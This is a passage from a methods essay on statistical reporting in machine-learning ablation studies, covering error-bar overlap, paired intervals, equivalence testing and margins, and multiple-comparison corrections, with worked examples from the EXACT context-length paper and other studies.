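If readers will compare bars anyway, an author can draw bars of the right length. For independent rows with equal standard errors, each bar should extend half of 2.77s, or 1.39s, so that the bars touch exactly where the difference becomes significant. That length corresponds to an 83% interval. Payton, Greenstone and Schenker (2003), in *Overlapping confidence intervals or standard error intervals*, arrived at 83–84%, and MacGregor-Fors and Payton found that 84% also worked best for most of the skewed distributions they simulated. (Their instructions multiply the standard error by 1.372, which gives an 83% interval. The multiplier for 84% is 1.405, but the difference hardly matters here.)

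The right length depends heavily on the correlation between the rows:

| Correlation between the two rows | Difference becomes significant at | Interval level at which touching bars mean p = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.77s | 83% |
| 0.5 | 1.96s | 67% |
| 0.8 | 1.24s | 46% |
| 0.95 | 0.62s | 24% |

Bars of one standard error, which AI companies tend to draw, lead to the opposite error when the rows are independent. The bars stop overlapping once the scores differ by 2s, but the p-value there is still 0.16. *Independent t tests and the 83 confidence interval* (2014) points out that a gap between such bars is weak evidence of a difference. If the two rows' scores have a correlation of 0.5, the point where the bars stop overlapping happens to match a test at the 5% level almost exactly. Wang's rule of thumb, that a paired difference has about the same standard error as one model's score, amounts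 to assuming that correlation.

Corotto (2020), in *Making the Error Bar Overlap Myth a Reality*, suggests drawing two bars per mean, one that matches p = 0.05 and a shorter one for p = 0.15, so that near misses are visible. Armstrong and Poirier run the proper test on every pair, find the single interval level at which overlap agrees with the most tests, and flag the pairs that still disagree. In the scholarship chart, any level from 81.7% to 86.3% reproduced all 30 test results.

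This works for a chart with a handful of rows. In a large grid, some pairs of variants are nearly identical and others are not, so a single bar length often won't work for every pair. Printing the difference that matters with a paired interval is simpler.

### EXACT, its normalized variant and the uniform boost

In Zhu and colleagues' weighting ablation, full EXACT gained 5.73 points over standard CPT on NoLiMa at trained lengths (4.91 to 6.48), and the version with a normalized loss gained 5.61 (4.82 to 6.37). The intervals overlap almost entirely, but this doesn't show that the two versions are equal.

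But each interval describes a gain over the baseline, not the difference between the two versions. Each gain has a standard error of about 0.40. From that alone, the standard error of the difference could be anywhere from about 0 to 0.80. A gap of 0.12 points would be distinguishable from zero near the bottom of that range, but near the top the interval for the difference would extend more than 1.5 points either way.

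A rough estimate is possible with one assumption. Both gains subtract the same baseline score, so if standard CPT happened to do badly on these questions, both gains rise together. If the three variants are equally noisy and equally correlated with one another, the correlation between the two gains is 0.5. The table applies that value to EXACT's lead over the normalized version and over the uniform boost. The brackets hold approximate 95% intervals:

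| Average | EXACT minus uniform boost | EXACT minus normalized EXACT |
|---|---|---|
| NoLiMa, trained lengths | +1.35 (+0.6 to +2.1) | +0.12 (−0.7 to +0.9) |
| NoLiMa, extrapolated lengths | +1.42 (+0.4 to +2.4) | +0.16 (−0.8 to +1.2) |
| RULER, trained lengths | +0.59 (+0.1 to +1.1) | +0.08 (−0.4 to +0.6) |
| RULER, extrapolated lengths | +0.75 (+0.2 to +1.3) | +0.08 (−0.5 to +0.7) |

For these two trained models, the claim that rarer context lengths need extra weight is probably right. The estimated intervals for the differences between EXACT and the uniform boost all exclude zero, and the first difference would be significant even if the two gains were independent. A reader who judged by overlap would dismiss the claim, because the printed intervals for EXACT and the uniform boost overlap on all four averages.

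There is no good evidence that EXACT beats the normalized version. Zhu and colleagues note that EXACT is strongest on every average and that the ordering is stable under resampling, but the gap of 0.12 points would be significant only if the two gains had a correlation of about 0.99. A second training seed could also reverse gaps this small. The description "nearly matches" is fair. The normalized version is a control, so it only has to clearly beat standard CPT, which it does.

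### Two reading rules from recent papers

Some authors now state a rule for interpreting their own small differences. *ActReview* (Ma, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) makes no strong claim from a small difference when the intervals overlap, and it calls differences under 2 points a trend. This guards against overclaiming, but it also discards real differences between closely related variants, as explained above. The word "trend" also suggests a direction that the data may not support.

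The other rule treats small gaps as ties. *Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* (2026) compares two ways of adapting a vision-language model to detect new kinds of objects from ten annotated images. One learns a few prompt tokens and leaves the model unchanged, and the other trains small added matrices with over 20,000 times as many parameters. Both score 14.2 on a 100-point detection scale. The paper says the scores come from single runs and that scores varied by 20–28% across seeds, so it tells readers to treat gaps below about 1 point on any one dataset as ties and the headline result as parity.

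The disclosure is better than most, but the threshold for a difference looks too low. If a method scores 10 on a dataset, a spread of 20–28% is 2 to 2.8 points, so a gap of 1.5 points would count as a difference even though another seed might erase it. "Tie" can also mean either that the methods are close or that the experiment can't distinguish them. A paper that mainly promises equal accuracy with a tiny fraction of the parameters needs the first meaning, and a single run of each method doesn't establish it.

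*RideWay* (2026), a benchmark for language agents, uses 90% intervals and explains that it reads most of them "defensively", to show that two quantities cannot be separated. It argues that a wider interval would only reinforce that conclusion. This is true, but it makes the conclusion weak, because a smaller experiment gives wider intervals and so makes more quantities inseparable. A claim of equality should require more evidence than this, and that evidence should get stronger as the experiment grows.

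### Testing for equality

An equivalence test reverses the usual null hypothesis and starts from the assumption that the true difference is at least as large as the planned equivalence margin δ, in one direction or the other. The standard procedure, two one-sided tests (TOST), uses one test to rule out a difference of −δ or lower and another to rule out a difference of +δ or higher, each at the 5% level. The author can claim equivalence only if both tests reject their null hypotheses.

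The two one-sided tests give the same answer as checking whether the whole 90% interval lies inside the margin, as Knopov and Shvai (2026) show in *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments*. The level is 90% because each test cuts 5% off one end. Using two tests doesn't require a stricter threshold, because both have to succeed.

Suppose a variant is 0.3 points ahead with a standard error of 0.4. The 90% interval (−0.36 to +0.96) fits inside a margin of ±1 point, but the 95% interval (−0.48 to +1.08) does not. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) recommends the stricter 95% interval. Either is defensible if the author chooses it beforehand and states which one the table uses.

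An interval can relate to zero and to the margin in several ways:

| 90% interval for the gain | Reading at a margin of ±1 point |
|---|---|
| −0.4 to +0.9 | Equivalent |
| +0.2 to +0.8 | Equivalent, although there is probably a small gain |
| +0.5 to +2.6 | Probably a gain, but possibly a negligible one |
| +1.3 to +3.0 | A gain larger than the margin |
| −1.8 to +2.2 | Undecided |

An interval can exclude zero and still lie inside the equivalence margin, as in the +0.2 to +0.8 row. This sounds contradictory but occurs in practice. In *Direct Preference Density Alignment for Conversational Audio Equalization* (2026), people rated the sound produced by a small trained model and by GPT-4o mini on a 5-point scale. The 90% interval for the difference ran from +0.002 to +0.229, inside a margin of ±0.25, so the paper declares the two equivalent even though the interval excludes zero. From these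 figures, a 95% interval would run from about −0.02 to +0.25, which includes zero and ends almost exactly on the margin. The equivalence claim is therefore correct under the paper's 90% rule but would be fragile under a 95% rule.

Many claims in ablation papers need only half of this. To show that a method using fewer resources does no harm, an author only has to rule out a drop in performance larger than the margin, because a gain of any size is welcome. This non-inferiority claim holds if the lower end of the interval is above −δ.

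Williams prefers a Bayesian version with a region of practical equivalence, which works like a margin. The analysis produces a probability distribution for the true difference, and the author calculates how much of it falls inside, above and below the region. If one of these three parts holds at least 95% of the probability, the author draws the matching conclusion. Otherwise the comparison is undecided. In the 200-question example, with a region of ±1 point and no strong prior belief, there is about a 94% probability that A is better by more than a point, 5% that the two are practically equivalent, and 1% that B is better by more than a point. The comparison is therefore narrowly undecided, even though its ordinary interval barely excluded zero.

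For right-or-wrong scores, Williams describes another version that uses only the questions on which the two models disagree. It treats the models as equivalent if A is right on about 45% to 55% of those questions. Models can fall far outside this region and still have nearly the same accuracy. If A alone is right on 18 of 10,000 questions and B alone on 2, A's share is 90%, but the accuracy gap is only 0.16 percentage points. An author making a claim about accuracy should set the region in percentage points of accuracy.

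### What a claim of equality costs

For two variants that answer the same questions, the number of questions needed to show equivalence is roughly

n = (1.645 + 1.28)² × p / δ²

where p is the share of questions on which exactly one variant is right. The 1.645 comes from the 5% one-sided tests and the 1.28 from 80% power. The formula assumes that the true difference is zero. In that case an estimate can stray past either edge of the margin, so each edge may account for only half of the 20% chance of failure. With 10% disagreement and a margin of 1 point, n is 8.56 × 0.1 / 0.0001, or about 8,600 questions.

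| Margin | Variants differ on 5% | Differ on 10% | Differ on 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| ±1 point | 4,300 | 8,600 | 17,100 |
| ±2 points | 1,100 | 2,100 | 4,300 |
| ±3 points | 480 | 950 | 1,900 |

This is only about 9% more questions than it takes to detect a true difference the size of the margin. The number is large because the margin is smaller than the gains one usually hopes to detect. Even a small true difference between the variants increases it quickly. If one variant is really half a point better, showing equivalence within 1 point takes nearly 25,000 questions at 10% disagreement.

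Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, applies this approach to claims that a compressed model, whose weights take up less memory, performs as well as the original. The paper's formula uses 0.84 where the calculation above uses 1.28, so its sample sizes give about 60% power when the two models are equal, instead of the stated 80%. For 10% disagreement and a 1-point margin, the formula gives 6,183 questions.

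The audit in the same paper doesn't depend on the formula. Singh collected 16 published claims of equivalence from method papers, model descriptions and software documentation. None stated a numerical margin in advance or released the question-by-question results for the tasks in the claim.

Singh also shows why a small gap in accuracy is poor evidence that two models are the same. Among 1,707 paired comparisons from public evaluation records, the two models had identical accuracy in 145, but in 128 of those they got different questions right. In a controlled test, two compression methods scored 0.58 points apart on 1,000 mathematics problems but disagreed on 17.7% of them. At that rate of disagreement, showing that two methods are equivalent within 2 points takes about 3,800 problems. In five of eight such comparisons, changing only the sample of calibration text reversed which method scored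 higher.

When the claim is that two training recipes perform equally well, the sample is the training runs, not the test questions. Knopov and Shvai re-examined one of Knopov's experiments, which had two runs of each of two training methods. The scores, which measure how well a model separates familiar from unfamiliar images on a scale from 0 to 1, differed by less than 0.006. Even so, an equivalence test with a margin of 0.01 gave a p-value of 0.33, which does not establish equivalence. Their simulations put the chance of success with two runs per method at about 3%, so the test was very likely to fail from the start. An 80% chance would have taken 12 runs per method, even if the methods were identical.

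Showing that two variants are equivalent within a margin δ takes about 17.1 × σ²/δ² unpaired runs of each, where σ is the standard deviation between seeds. Kirouane and Petrocheilos measured a σ of 4.4 points for Greek fine-tuning, so equivalence within 1 point would take about 330 runs of each variant. In the pre-pretraining experiment of Yamaguchi and colleagues, the paired differences had a standard deviation τ of only 0.12, and three pairs give a 90% interval of about ±0.2. Whether a paper can feasibly show that two recipes are equal therefore depends almost entirely on τ. Knopov and Shvai suggest planning with the upper end of a confidence interval for the variance in a pilot, since the pilot's estimate often leads to too few runs.

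### Whether EXACT preserves ordinary question answering

In their abstract, Zhu and colleagues call ordinary question answering preserved, based on an average change of +0.24 points with no interval or margin. These are the six changes behind that average:

| Benchmark | Standard CPT | EXACT | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 47.95 | 49.63 | +1.68 |
| GSM8K | 11.17 | 11.25 | +0.08 |
| ARC-Challenge | 45.37 | 45.37 | 0.00 |
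| HellaSwag | 65.69 | 65.68 | −0.01 |
| PIQA | 75.07 | 75.00 | −0.07 |
| WinoGrande | 65.93 | 65.72 | −0.21 |

With the same MMLU gain, each of the other five benchmarks could have lost a third of a point and the average change would still have been zero. Because one large gain can offset several losses, the average is a poor summary for a claim of no harm.

Still, the average probably passes a reasonable test. If the two variants disagree on 12% of questions (the median in Singh's collection) and the noise is the same in all three models (the least favourable case), the standard error of the average change is about 0.3 points. The 90% interval then runs from roughly −0.3 to +0.8, which would rule out an average loss of 1 point for these trained models.

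Equality is harder to show on the separate benchmarks, because four of the six have only about 1,200 to 1,800 questions. On the same assumption about disagreement, the lower end of the 90% interval for WinoGrande is a loss of 1.1 to 1.8 points, depending on how much the three models' errors coincide. A proper test would probably support the claim that no benchmark fell by more than 2 points, but probably not the same claim with a limit of 1 point. GSM8K adds little reassurance, since the models solve only 11% of its problems and their scores have little room to fall.

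The choice of models limits the claim more than the noise does. The three tested models, Qwen2.5-1.5B, Qwen2.5-3B and LLaMA-3.2-3B, are the only three that trained with an 8K window. The paper has no such test for the two models with a 4K window, or for the two that went on to 16K with a different mixture of text. Running these evaluations on all seven pairs of models would need no further training, and reporting a paired interval for each benchmark would provide the evidence that the abstract's claim needs.

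### How to choose a margin, and how the choice goes wrong

A margin is a judgement about how large a difference matters, so it can't be calculated from the test data and is best justified by something outside the experiment. The ECE/CS playbook suggests tying it to a service agreement, an energy budget or a known noise floor, which are easier to defend than a round number. Williams considers 1 point of accuracy a reasonable default but adds that it depends on the error rate. Going from 95% to 96% removes a fifth of the errors, while a 1-point change at 75% matters much less.

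In an ablation grid, the natural reference for the equivalence margin is the gain claimed for the full method. Five of the 28 main EXACT gains have 95% intervals that lie entirely within ±2 points, including the +1.09 on RULER for Qwen2.5-7B at trained lengths. With a 2-point margin, an author would have to call EXACT and standard CPT equivalent in those rows. That may be sensible, but the author can't use a 2-point margin to show that ordinary question answering is preserved and then count a 1-point gain as an improvement.

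Other papers run into this problem. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) tests equivalence within 5 points but elsewhere uses 5 points as the threshold for an effect that matters. As the paper notes, its equivalence result is therefore compatible with an effect at that threshold. *NOLLI* (2026), a puzzle benchmark in Korean and English, finds all 12 tested models equivalent across the two languages at a margin of ±10 points, although four show significant differences of up to 4.8 points. The margin suits the benchmark because it matches the tolerance its designers allow when sorting puzzles by difficulty, but it is too wide for ranking models, where 4.8 points is a large gap.

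Some authors derive the margin from the spread of the scores. The audio paper cites a rule of half a standard deviation, which would give ±0.44 rating points, but uses a tighter margin of ±0.25. *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* (2026) sets the margin at 3 points on a 100-point scale, because this is about 0.2 standard deviations and smaller than the typical disagreement between human annotators. The second reason is the stronger one, since a difference that careful annotators can't agree on is hard to call important.

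Perversely, an equivalence margin based on spread widens as the data get noisier, so larger differences count as equivalent. For measures that are hard to interpret, Williams mentions a standard margin of 0.1 standard deviations of the paired differences. For right-or-wrong answers, this would give a margin of ±3.2 points with 10% disagreement and ±4.5 points with 20%. Accuracy is easy to interpret, so it doesn't need this rule.

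A margin can also depend on the results themselves. *Efficient Transformer-Inspired Variants of Physics-Informed Deep Operator Networks* (2025) sets it at one fifth of the baseline's smallest error across the test cases, and presents this as more objective than picking a number. The rule is explicit, and using the smallest error makes it strict. But a different test set would have produced a different margin, and the equivalence test does not account for that uncertainty. Taking the baseline's error from earlier runs would avoid this problem, but a weaker baseline would still produce a wider margin.

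A small change in the margin often changes which rows count as equivalent. *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts* (2026) compares ways of routing text through a model's specialized parts. Five of ten pairs were equivalent at a margin of 0.02 in the loss, and all ten were at 0.03. Retraining one configuration with another seed moved its loss by 0.013, so either margin could be defended. An author who chose the margin after seeing the data could report either result, so it helps readers that the paper reports both.

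Such sensitivity checks can weaken a finding of equivalence only if they use a narrower margin. Two variants that are equivalent within 3 points are also equivalent within 5 and 7, so the wider margins that the translation paper adds can't weaken a positive result. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) sets its main margin at 5 points because the gaps between its groups of models are 30 to 48 points, and it also tests 3 and 7. Of those two extra tests, only the one at 3 could weaken a finding of equivalence at 5.

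An author without a convincing margin can report the smallest margin that the data support. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, does this by giving the smallest range around zero that contains the whole 90% interval. For the variant that was 0.3 points ahead with an interval of −0.36 to +0.96, that range is ±0.96. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) uses a similar bound and argues that it keeps authors from choosing the margin themselves. Readers can then apply their own standard. Kaplan also gives ±5 points as a reference and admits that it wasn't fixed before the measurements, which is the right way to report a margin chosen late.

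This is also more useful than a failed equivalence test against an arbitrary margin. In *The Organization of Inference* (2026), two versions of a 40-task comparison found success rates 10.00 and 9.58 points lower, against a margin of ±10. The equivalence p-values were 0.500 and 0.471, close to 0.5 because the estimates were on or near the margin. The paper correctly reports that equivalence was not shown, and says that the records contain no outside reason for choosing 10.

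Even with a well-chosen margin, a finding of equivalence applies only to the conditions tested. Kaplan trained a model on medical advice, three quarters of it subtly harmful, and compared it with a copy trained on correct advice only. When the models reasoned before answering, their rates of acceptable answers on one set of questions differed by 1.2 points (95% interval −3.2 to +1.4), so they would count as equivalent within a 5-point margin. With reasoning switched off, the difference was 30 points.

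Equivalence margins add up over successive comparisons. If an author simplifies a method in five steps and shows that each version is equivalent to the previous one within a 1-point margin, the final version could be up to 5 points worse than the original. Comparing each version with the original avoids this.

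## Correcting for many comparisons and for picking the best row

Suppose a method has no effect and its author tests it in 28 independent cells at the 5% level. The chance that no test is significant is 0.95²⁸, or 24%, so the chance of at least one false positive is 76%. Some false positives would be losses, which few authors would highlight, but the chance of at least one significant gain is still 51%.

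Cells in a real grid are rarely independent. The four EXACT rows for each model come from the same pair of trained models, so one lucky training run could improve all four. Positive correlation makes a false positive somewhere in the grid less likely, but when one occurs, others tend to occur with it, and a reader may mistake them for independent confirmations.

A claim that a method helps in every row needs no correction. To support the claim that EXACT improves all 28 comparisons, the author can test each row at the ordinary 5% level, but every row must pass. By the published intervals only 26 do, so the claim narrowly fails. The author does need a correction to claim that the method helps in particular rows, or in at least one row, because each extra row is then another chance of a false positive.

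### Which comparisons form the family

The simplest correction divides 0.05 by the number of comparisons in the family, so the test gets stricter as the author counts more comparisons. For EXACT, a reasonable author could count the four rows of one model (a threshold of 0.0125), the 14 rows of one benchmark (0.0036), the 28 rows of the main table (0.0018), or those 28 rows plus the 20 comparisons from the weighting ablation (0.0010). Qwen2.5-7B's gain of 1.18 points on RULER at extrapolated lengths has a p-value of about 0.004, so it is significant only in the family of four.

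The same thing happens in the physics benchmark of Saha and colleagues, who compare four changes to the input across six models and add further changes in an appendix. Adding the relevant equations raised one model's accuracy by 5.2 points (1.7 to 9.0), while the intervals for the other five models include zero. The interval for that model implies a p-value of about 0.005. Multiplying by 6 to correct for the number of models gives 0.03, which is still significant, but multiplying by 24 to correct for every combination of change and model gives 0.13. Asking the same model to check the remaining possibilities added 10.1 points (5.6 to 14.9), which remains significant with either correction.

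Authors can disagree about the family because they have different errors in mind. Someone deciding whether to use EXACT on Qwen2.5-7B needs only that model's four rows to be reliable. Someone who will quote whichever of the 28 rows looks best needs a correction that covers all 28. A practical rule is to include every result the author would have highlighted had it been significant. Comparisons that the author ran but left out of the paper belong in the family too, as Chandrahas argues. The six question-answering benchmarks support a separate claim, that the method does no harm, so it is reasonable to treat them as a separate family. Without a boundary of this kind, the family would grow to include everything a lab has ever tested.

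### Bonferroni, Holm and Benjamini-Hochberg

All three procedures start from a list of m p-values.

- **Bonferroni.** Compare every p-value with 0.05/m.
- **Holm.** Sort the p-values from smallest to largest. Compare the smallest with 0.05/m, the next with 0.05/(m−1), and so on. Stop at the first one that fails, and treat it and all larger ones as not significant.
- **Benjamini-Hochberg.** Sort the p-values in the same way and compare the k-th smallest with 0.05 × k/m. Find the largest one that passes, and declare it and all smaller ones significant, even if some of those missed their own thresholds.

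With five p-values, the results can differ a good deal:

| p-value | Bonferroni threshold | Holm threshold | Benjamini-Hochberg threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.004 | 0.010, passes | 0.010, passes | 0.010, passes |
| 0.011 | 0.010, fails | 0.0125, passes | 0.020, passes |
| 0.020 | 0.010, fails | 0.0167, fails | 0.030, passes |
| 0.035 | 0.010, fails | stopped | 0.040, passes |
| 0.200 | 0.010, fails | stopped | 0.050, fails |

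Bonferroni and Holm both keep the family-wise error rate, the chance of even one false positive in the family, at 5% or less, however the tests depend on one another. Williams notes that Bonferroni needs only Boole's inequality, by which the chance that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their separate chances. Some texts wrongly state that it assumes independence. Holm's looser thresholds are safe because the procedure has set aside only real effects when it reaches the first comparison with no real effect, so the number still on the list is at least the number of comparisons with no effect. Holm never finds fewer significant results than Bonferroni, so the main reason to use Bonferroni is that it converts easily into intervals.

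Benjamini-Hochberg controls the false discovery rate, the expected share of false positives among the results that the author declares significant. The guarantee holds when the tests are independent or positively correlated. To keep it under arbitrary dependence among 28 tests, an author would have to divide the thresholds by about 3.9. The guarantee covers the whole list of significant results. With the rate set at 5%, an author who declares 20 gains significant can expect up to one of them to be false, but if the abstract quotes a single row from the list, the 5% does not apply to that row.

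Easy comparisons also make Benjamini-Hochberg more lenient with doubtful ones. Suppose two doubtful rows have p-values of 0.03 and 0.60. If they are the only rows in the family, neither passes. If the author adds 26 obvious gains, the threshold for the row at 0.03 rises from 0.025 to 0.048, and it passes. Holm's threshold for that row is 0.025 in both cases.

This property of Holm makes the choice of family less contentious. Chandrahas found that three of the eight gaps between neighbours on the nine-model leaderboard were not significant after a Holm correction over all 36 pairs. All three have an adjusted p-value of 0.065, which is three times the smallest of their raw p-values, because a Holm-adjusted value cannot be lower than the one before it. Correcting over only the eight neighbouring pairs would have given the same 0.065, since the other pairs are all clearly different and only the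 number of doubtful pairs matters.

### Intervals for the whole grid at once

Ordinary 95% intervals in a table column are pointwise, meaning that each has 95% coverage on its own. Saha and colleagues state that their intervals are pointwise and have no joint coverage, a one-sentence disclosure that few papers make. Simultaneous intervals are wider, so that in 95% of repetitions *all* of them contain their true values.

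Bonferroni gives simultaneous intervals by replacing the usual multiplier of 1.96 standard errors with 3.12 for 28 comparisons. This is wider than necessary if the cells are strongly correlated, and the bootstrap can measure how much wider:

1. Compute the gain and its standard error in every cell.
2. Resample the questions, or whole clusters of them. Where several cells share questions, use the same draw for all of them.
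3. Recompute every gain. For each cell, divide the distance between the resampled gain and the original gain by the cell's standard error.
4. Record only the largest of these 28 ratios, ignoring signs.
5. Repeat at least 10,000 times and take the 95th percentile of the recorded values. This is the multiplier for every interval in the grid.

The guarantee is approximate, as with any bootstrap, and improves as the number of questions grows. Gelman, Hill and Yajima (2012), in *Why We (Usually) Don’t Have to Worry About Multiple Comparisons*, trace corrections of this type to a 1993 book by Westfall and Young and describe them as a way to limit false positives without giving up too much power.

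This method narrows the intervals only modestly unless the gains are highly correlated. If every pair of the 28 gains had a correlation of 0.5, the multiplier would be about 3.0 instead of Bonferroni's 3.12, and at 0.9 it would be about 2.5. In the EXACT grid, gains from seven different pairs of models are probably only weakly correlated, even on shared questions, so the intervals would be close to Bonferroni's. The method is more useful for a weighting ablation, where every row subtracts the same baseline on the same questions. Step 2 is easy to get wrong there, because resampling each cell separately destroys the dependence the method uses.

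### The EXACT gains after correction

Zhu and colleagues print intervals but no p-values. A 95% interval is about 3.92 standard errors wide, so its width divided by 3.92 gives an approximate standard error, and the gain divided by that gives a p-value. The four gains on Qwen2.5-7B show how the corrections differ when applied to the family of 28:

| Qwen2.5-7B | Gain and published interval | Standard error | p-value | Bonferroni | Holm | Benjamini-Hochberg |
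|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RULER, trained | +1.09 (+0.41 to +1.69) | 0.33 | 0.0008 | kept | kept | kept |
| RULER, extrapolated | +1.18 (+0.32 to +1.93) | 0.41 | 0.004 | dropped | kept | kept |
| NoLiMa, extrapolated | +1.35 (+0.03 to +2.49) | 0.63 | 0.031 | dropped | dropped | kept |
| NoLiMa, trained | +0.91 (−0.02 to +1.76) | 0.45 | 0.045 | dropped | dropped | kept |

Benjamini-Hochberg keeps the gain in the last row even though its published interval includes zero. The published interval extends 0.93 points below the gain but only 0.85 above it. Dividing its full width by 3.92 to get the standard error treats the interval as symmetric. The symmetric interval would be +0.02 to +1.80, which excludes zero, so the p-value falls just under 0.05.

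The question is whether the gain is above zero, so the lower half of the interval is the relevant part. The standard error can come from that half alone, by dividing the distance from the gain to the lower end by 1.96. The number of gains that survive depends slightly on this choice:

| Correction over 28 comparisons | Standard error from the full width | Standard error from the lower half |
|---|---|---|
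| None | 28 | 26 |
| Bonferroni | 22 | 22 |
| Holm | 25 | 24 |
| Benjamini-Hochberg | 28 | 26 |

(For the two NoLiMa gains on LLaMA-3.2-1B, +5.80 and +3.12, these counts assume the same noise as for the smallest Qwen, which has the same training window and test lengths. Both gains are then more than four standard errors above zero.)

The right-hand column matches the published intervals more closely. Benjamini-Hochberg gives the same counts as no correction, because most gains have such small p-values that its thresholds for the doubtful ones are close to 0.05. Qwen2.5-7B's extrapolated NoLiMa gain only just passes, with a p-value of 0.0450 against a threshold of 0.0464. The six gains that Bonferroni drops are all below 2 points, and three are on Qwen2.5-7B. So the paper's main result holds under all of the corrections, but the evidence on the largest Qwen model is weak.

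Zhu and colleagues could do this properly with the resampled gains they already have, because doubling the share at or below zero gives a p-value without assuming symmetry. At Bonferroni's threshold, fewer than 0.1% of the resampled gains may fall at or below zero. That allows none in 1,000 resamples and at most nine in 9,999, so 100,000 resamples would be sensible.

A stricter significance threshold can't account for variation between training runs that was never measured. The RULER gain of 1.09 points on Qwen2.5-7B remains significant under all three correction procedures. But if the gain varied between training seeds with a standard deviation of only half a point, its standard error would rise from 0.33 to 0.60, and it would no longer be significant even without a correction.

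### Whether a hierarchical model makes corrections unnecessary

Gelman and colleagues reject the premise behind all of these procedures because they doubt that any real effect is exactly zero. A false positive in the strict sense therefore rarely matters to them. They worry more about getting the sign of an effect wrong or exaggerating its size, and a noisy comparison that reaches significance is likely to exaggerate it.

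They also object that corrections widen each interval but leave the estimate unchanged. Their alternative is a hierarchical model, which treats the true effects as draws from a common distribution and so pulls the estimates towards one another, the noisiest ones most. This shrinks extreme results from small cells. In their example, a programme for premature babies at eight sites, seven site effects were significant without correction, five with Bonferroni and six with Benjamini-Hochberg. They argue that the lost effects were probably real. In a later blog post, Gelman (2017) adds that researchers should model all of their comparisons together instead of picking two or three and adjusting the p-values.

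The argument in *Bayesian inference completely solves the multiple comparisons problem* (2016) assumes that both the prior distribution and the model of the data are correct. In *Should we be concerned about multiple comparisons in hierarchical Bayesian models?* (2019), Ogle, Peltier and colleagues tested messier data. They simulated 201,600 datasets with 5, 10 or 20 groups, fitted a hierarchical model to each, and counted how often the fit showed a difference between groups whose true means were equal. Strong pooling, which pulls the groups' estimates close together, reduced both false and true positives. With weak to moderate pooling, even slightly unequal amounts of data per group could push the family-wise error rate above 5%.

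Gelman and colleagues could answer that the simulation deliberately set some of the group means exactly equal, which they consider unrealistic. Exactly equal means are more realistic in an ablation grid than in education research, because removing a part often changes almost nothing. *Gelman recognizes his error-statistical (Bayesian) foundations* (2014) quotes Gelman as saying that "now I spend lots of time worrying about multiple comparisons", and links the remark to his work with Loken on analysis choices that depend on the data. A hierarchical model of the final table can't account for those choices.

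Machine-learning authors haven't settled how to handle multiple Bayesian comparisons. *A Bayesian Bradley-Terry model to compare multiple ML algorithms on multiple data* (2022) calls the issue unclear. Williams agrees with Gelman and colleagues on the principle and adds that a region of practical equivalence also helps, but recommends simple pairwise comparisons with a reference method and leaves a hierarchical model over methods to future work.

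The simplest version wouldn't help much on the EXACT grid. The 28 gains average 4.8 points with a standard deviation of 4.5, while most of their standard errors are well below 1 point. A model with one common distribution would therefore attribute nearly all of the variation to real differences between rows and would hardly pool them. It would also pull the weakest gains up. For example, Qwen2.5-7B's doubtful +0.91 would become about +0.95, with an interval that excludes zero. Pooling only similar rows would be more sensible, but the result would depend on which rows the author considers similar, which is no easier to agree on than the family of comparisons.

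### The best of 15 variants

Corrections deal with the number of claims. A different error arises when an author tries many variants and reports the one with the highest score. If 15 variants are equally good and their scores have independent, normally distributed errors, the highest score is on average 1.7 standard errors above the true value. Its printed interval is centred on a number that is too high, so it misses more often than it should:

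| Equally good variants | Average excess of the highest score | Coverage of its ordinary 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.2 standard errors | 88% |
| 15 | 1.7 standard errors | 68% |
| 50 | 2.2 standard errors | 28% |
| 100 | 2.5 standard errors | 8% |

The excess is smaller when one variant really is much better than the others, because luck then has little effect on which one scores highest. It is also smaller when the variants share their errors. If 15 variants answer the same questions and their scores have a correlation of 0.8, the excess is about 0.8 standard errors. Variants are less likely to share seed noise, so it is less likely to cancel.

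Kirouane and Petrocheilos compared 15 variants in their Greek fine-tuning project. The best scored 76.5, about 7 points above the average of all 15. They estimated a standard deviation of 4.4 points between seeds. If all 15 variants were equally good, that much noise would still put the best one about 7.6 points above the average. The data recipe probably had some effect, but seed noise alone is enough to explain the winner's lead.

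Bolding has this problem in every column, because authors usually bold the highest number and readers take it as the winner. In the EXACT weighting ablation, the full method beats its normalized version by 0.12 points on NoLiMa at trained lengths, and the standard error of that difference is probably about 0.4. Even if 0.12 were the true difference, a new sample of questions would reverse the order about 38% of the time.

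A better convention is to bold every row that isn't statistically distinguishable from the best. Williams describes a formal version, the model confidence set of Hansen and co-authors. It tests whether all the variants perform equally well. If the test rejects equality, the procedure removes a variant by a fixed rule and tests the rest again, until the test no longer rejects equality. The remaining set contains the best variant with a stated level of confidence. For the EXACT ablation, the set would probably contain the full method and the normalized version. With noisy data the set is large, and a mostly bold column correctly shows that the benchmark can't separate the methods.

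### Tuning on the test set and configurations left out of the table

Choosing settings by their test scores is the same kind of selection, even if the author doesn't think of the settings as variants. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar et al., 2025) reports that, for models trained to solve mathematics problems, scores on small benchmarks such as the 30-problem AIME'24 varied between evaluation seeds with a standard deviation of 5 to 15 points. If the standard deviation is 5 points, the best of five evaluation runs is on average nearly 6 points above the model's mean score.

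They also found that changing the temperature, which controls how random the sampled answers are, moved scores by up to 15%, and they advise comparing each model at its own best temperature. This is fair to every model, but it can inflate scores if the temperature is chosen on the test problems. Suppose 11 temperatures are equally good for a model, and each score is an average of ten runs with a standard deviation of 5 points. The best of the 11 scores would be about 2.5 points too high. Choosing the temperature on separate problems avoids this.

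When Hochlehnert and colleagues re-evaluated published methods under one standard setup, the scores of several models with 1.5 billion parameters dropped substantially from the original reports. The remaining improvements were within the range of the base model's own scores. Selection could plausibly have caused the drops, but so could the different software and sampling settings in the original papers, and the re-evaluation can't separate the two. They also report that models trained with reinforcement learning did markedly worse on the newer AIME'25, which fits the idea that developers had, perhaps unknowingly, tuned to the older test, while models trained with supervised fine-tuning held up better.

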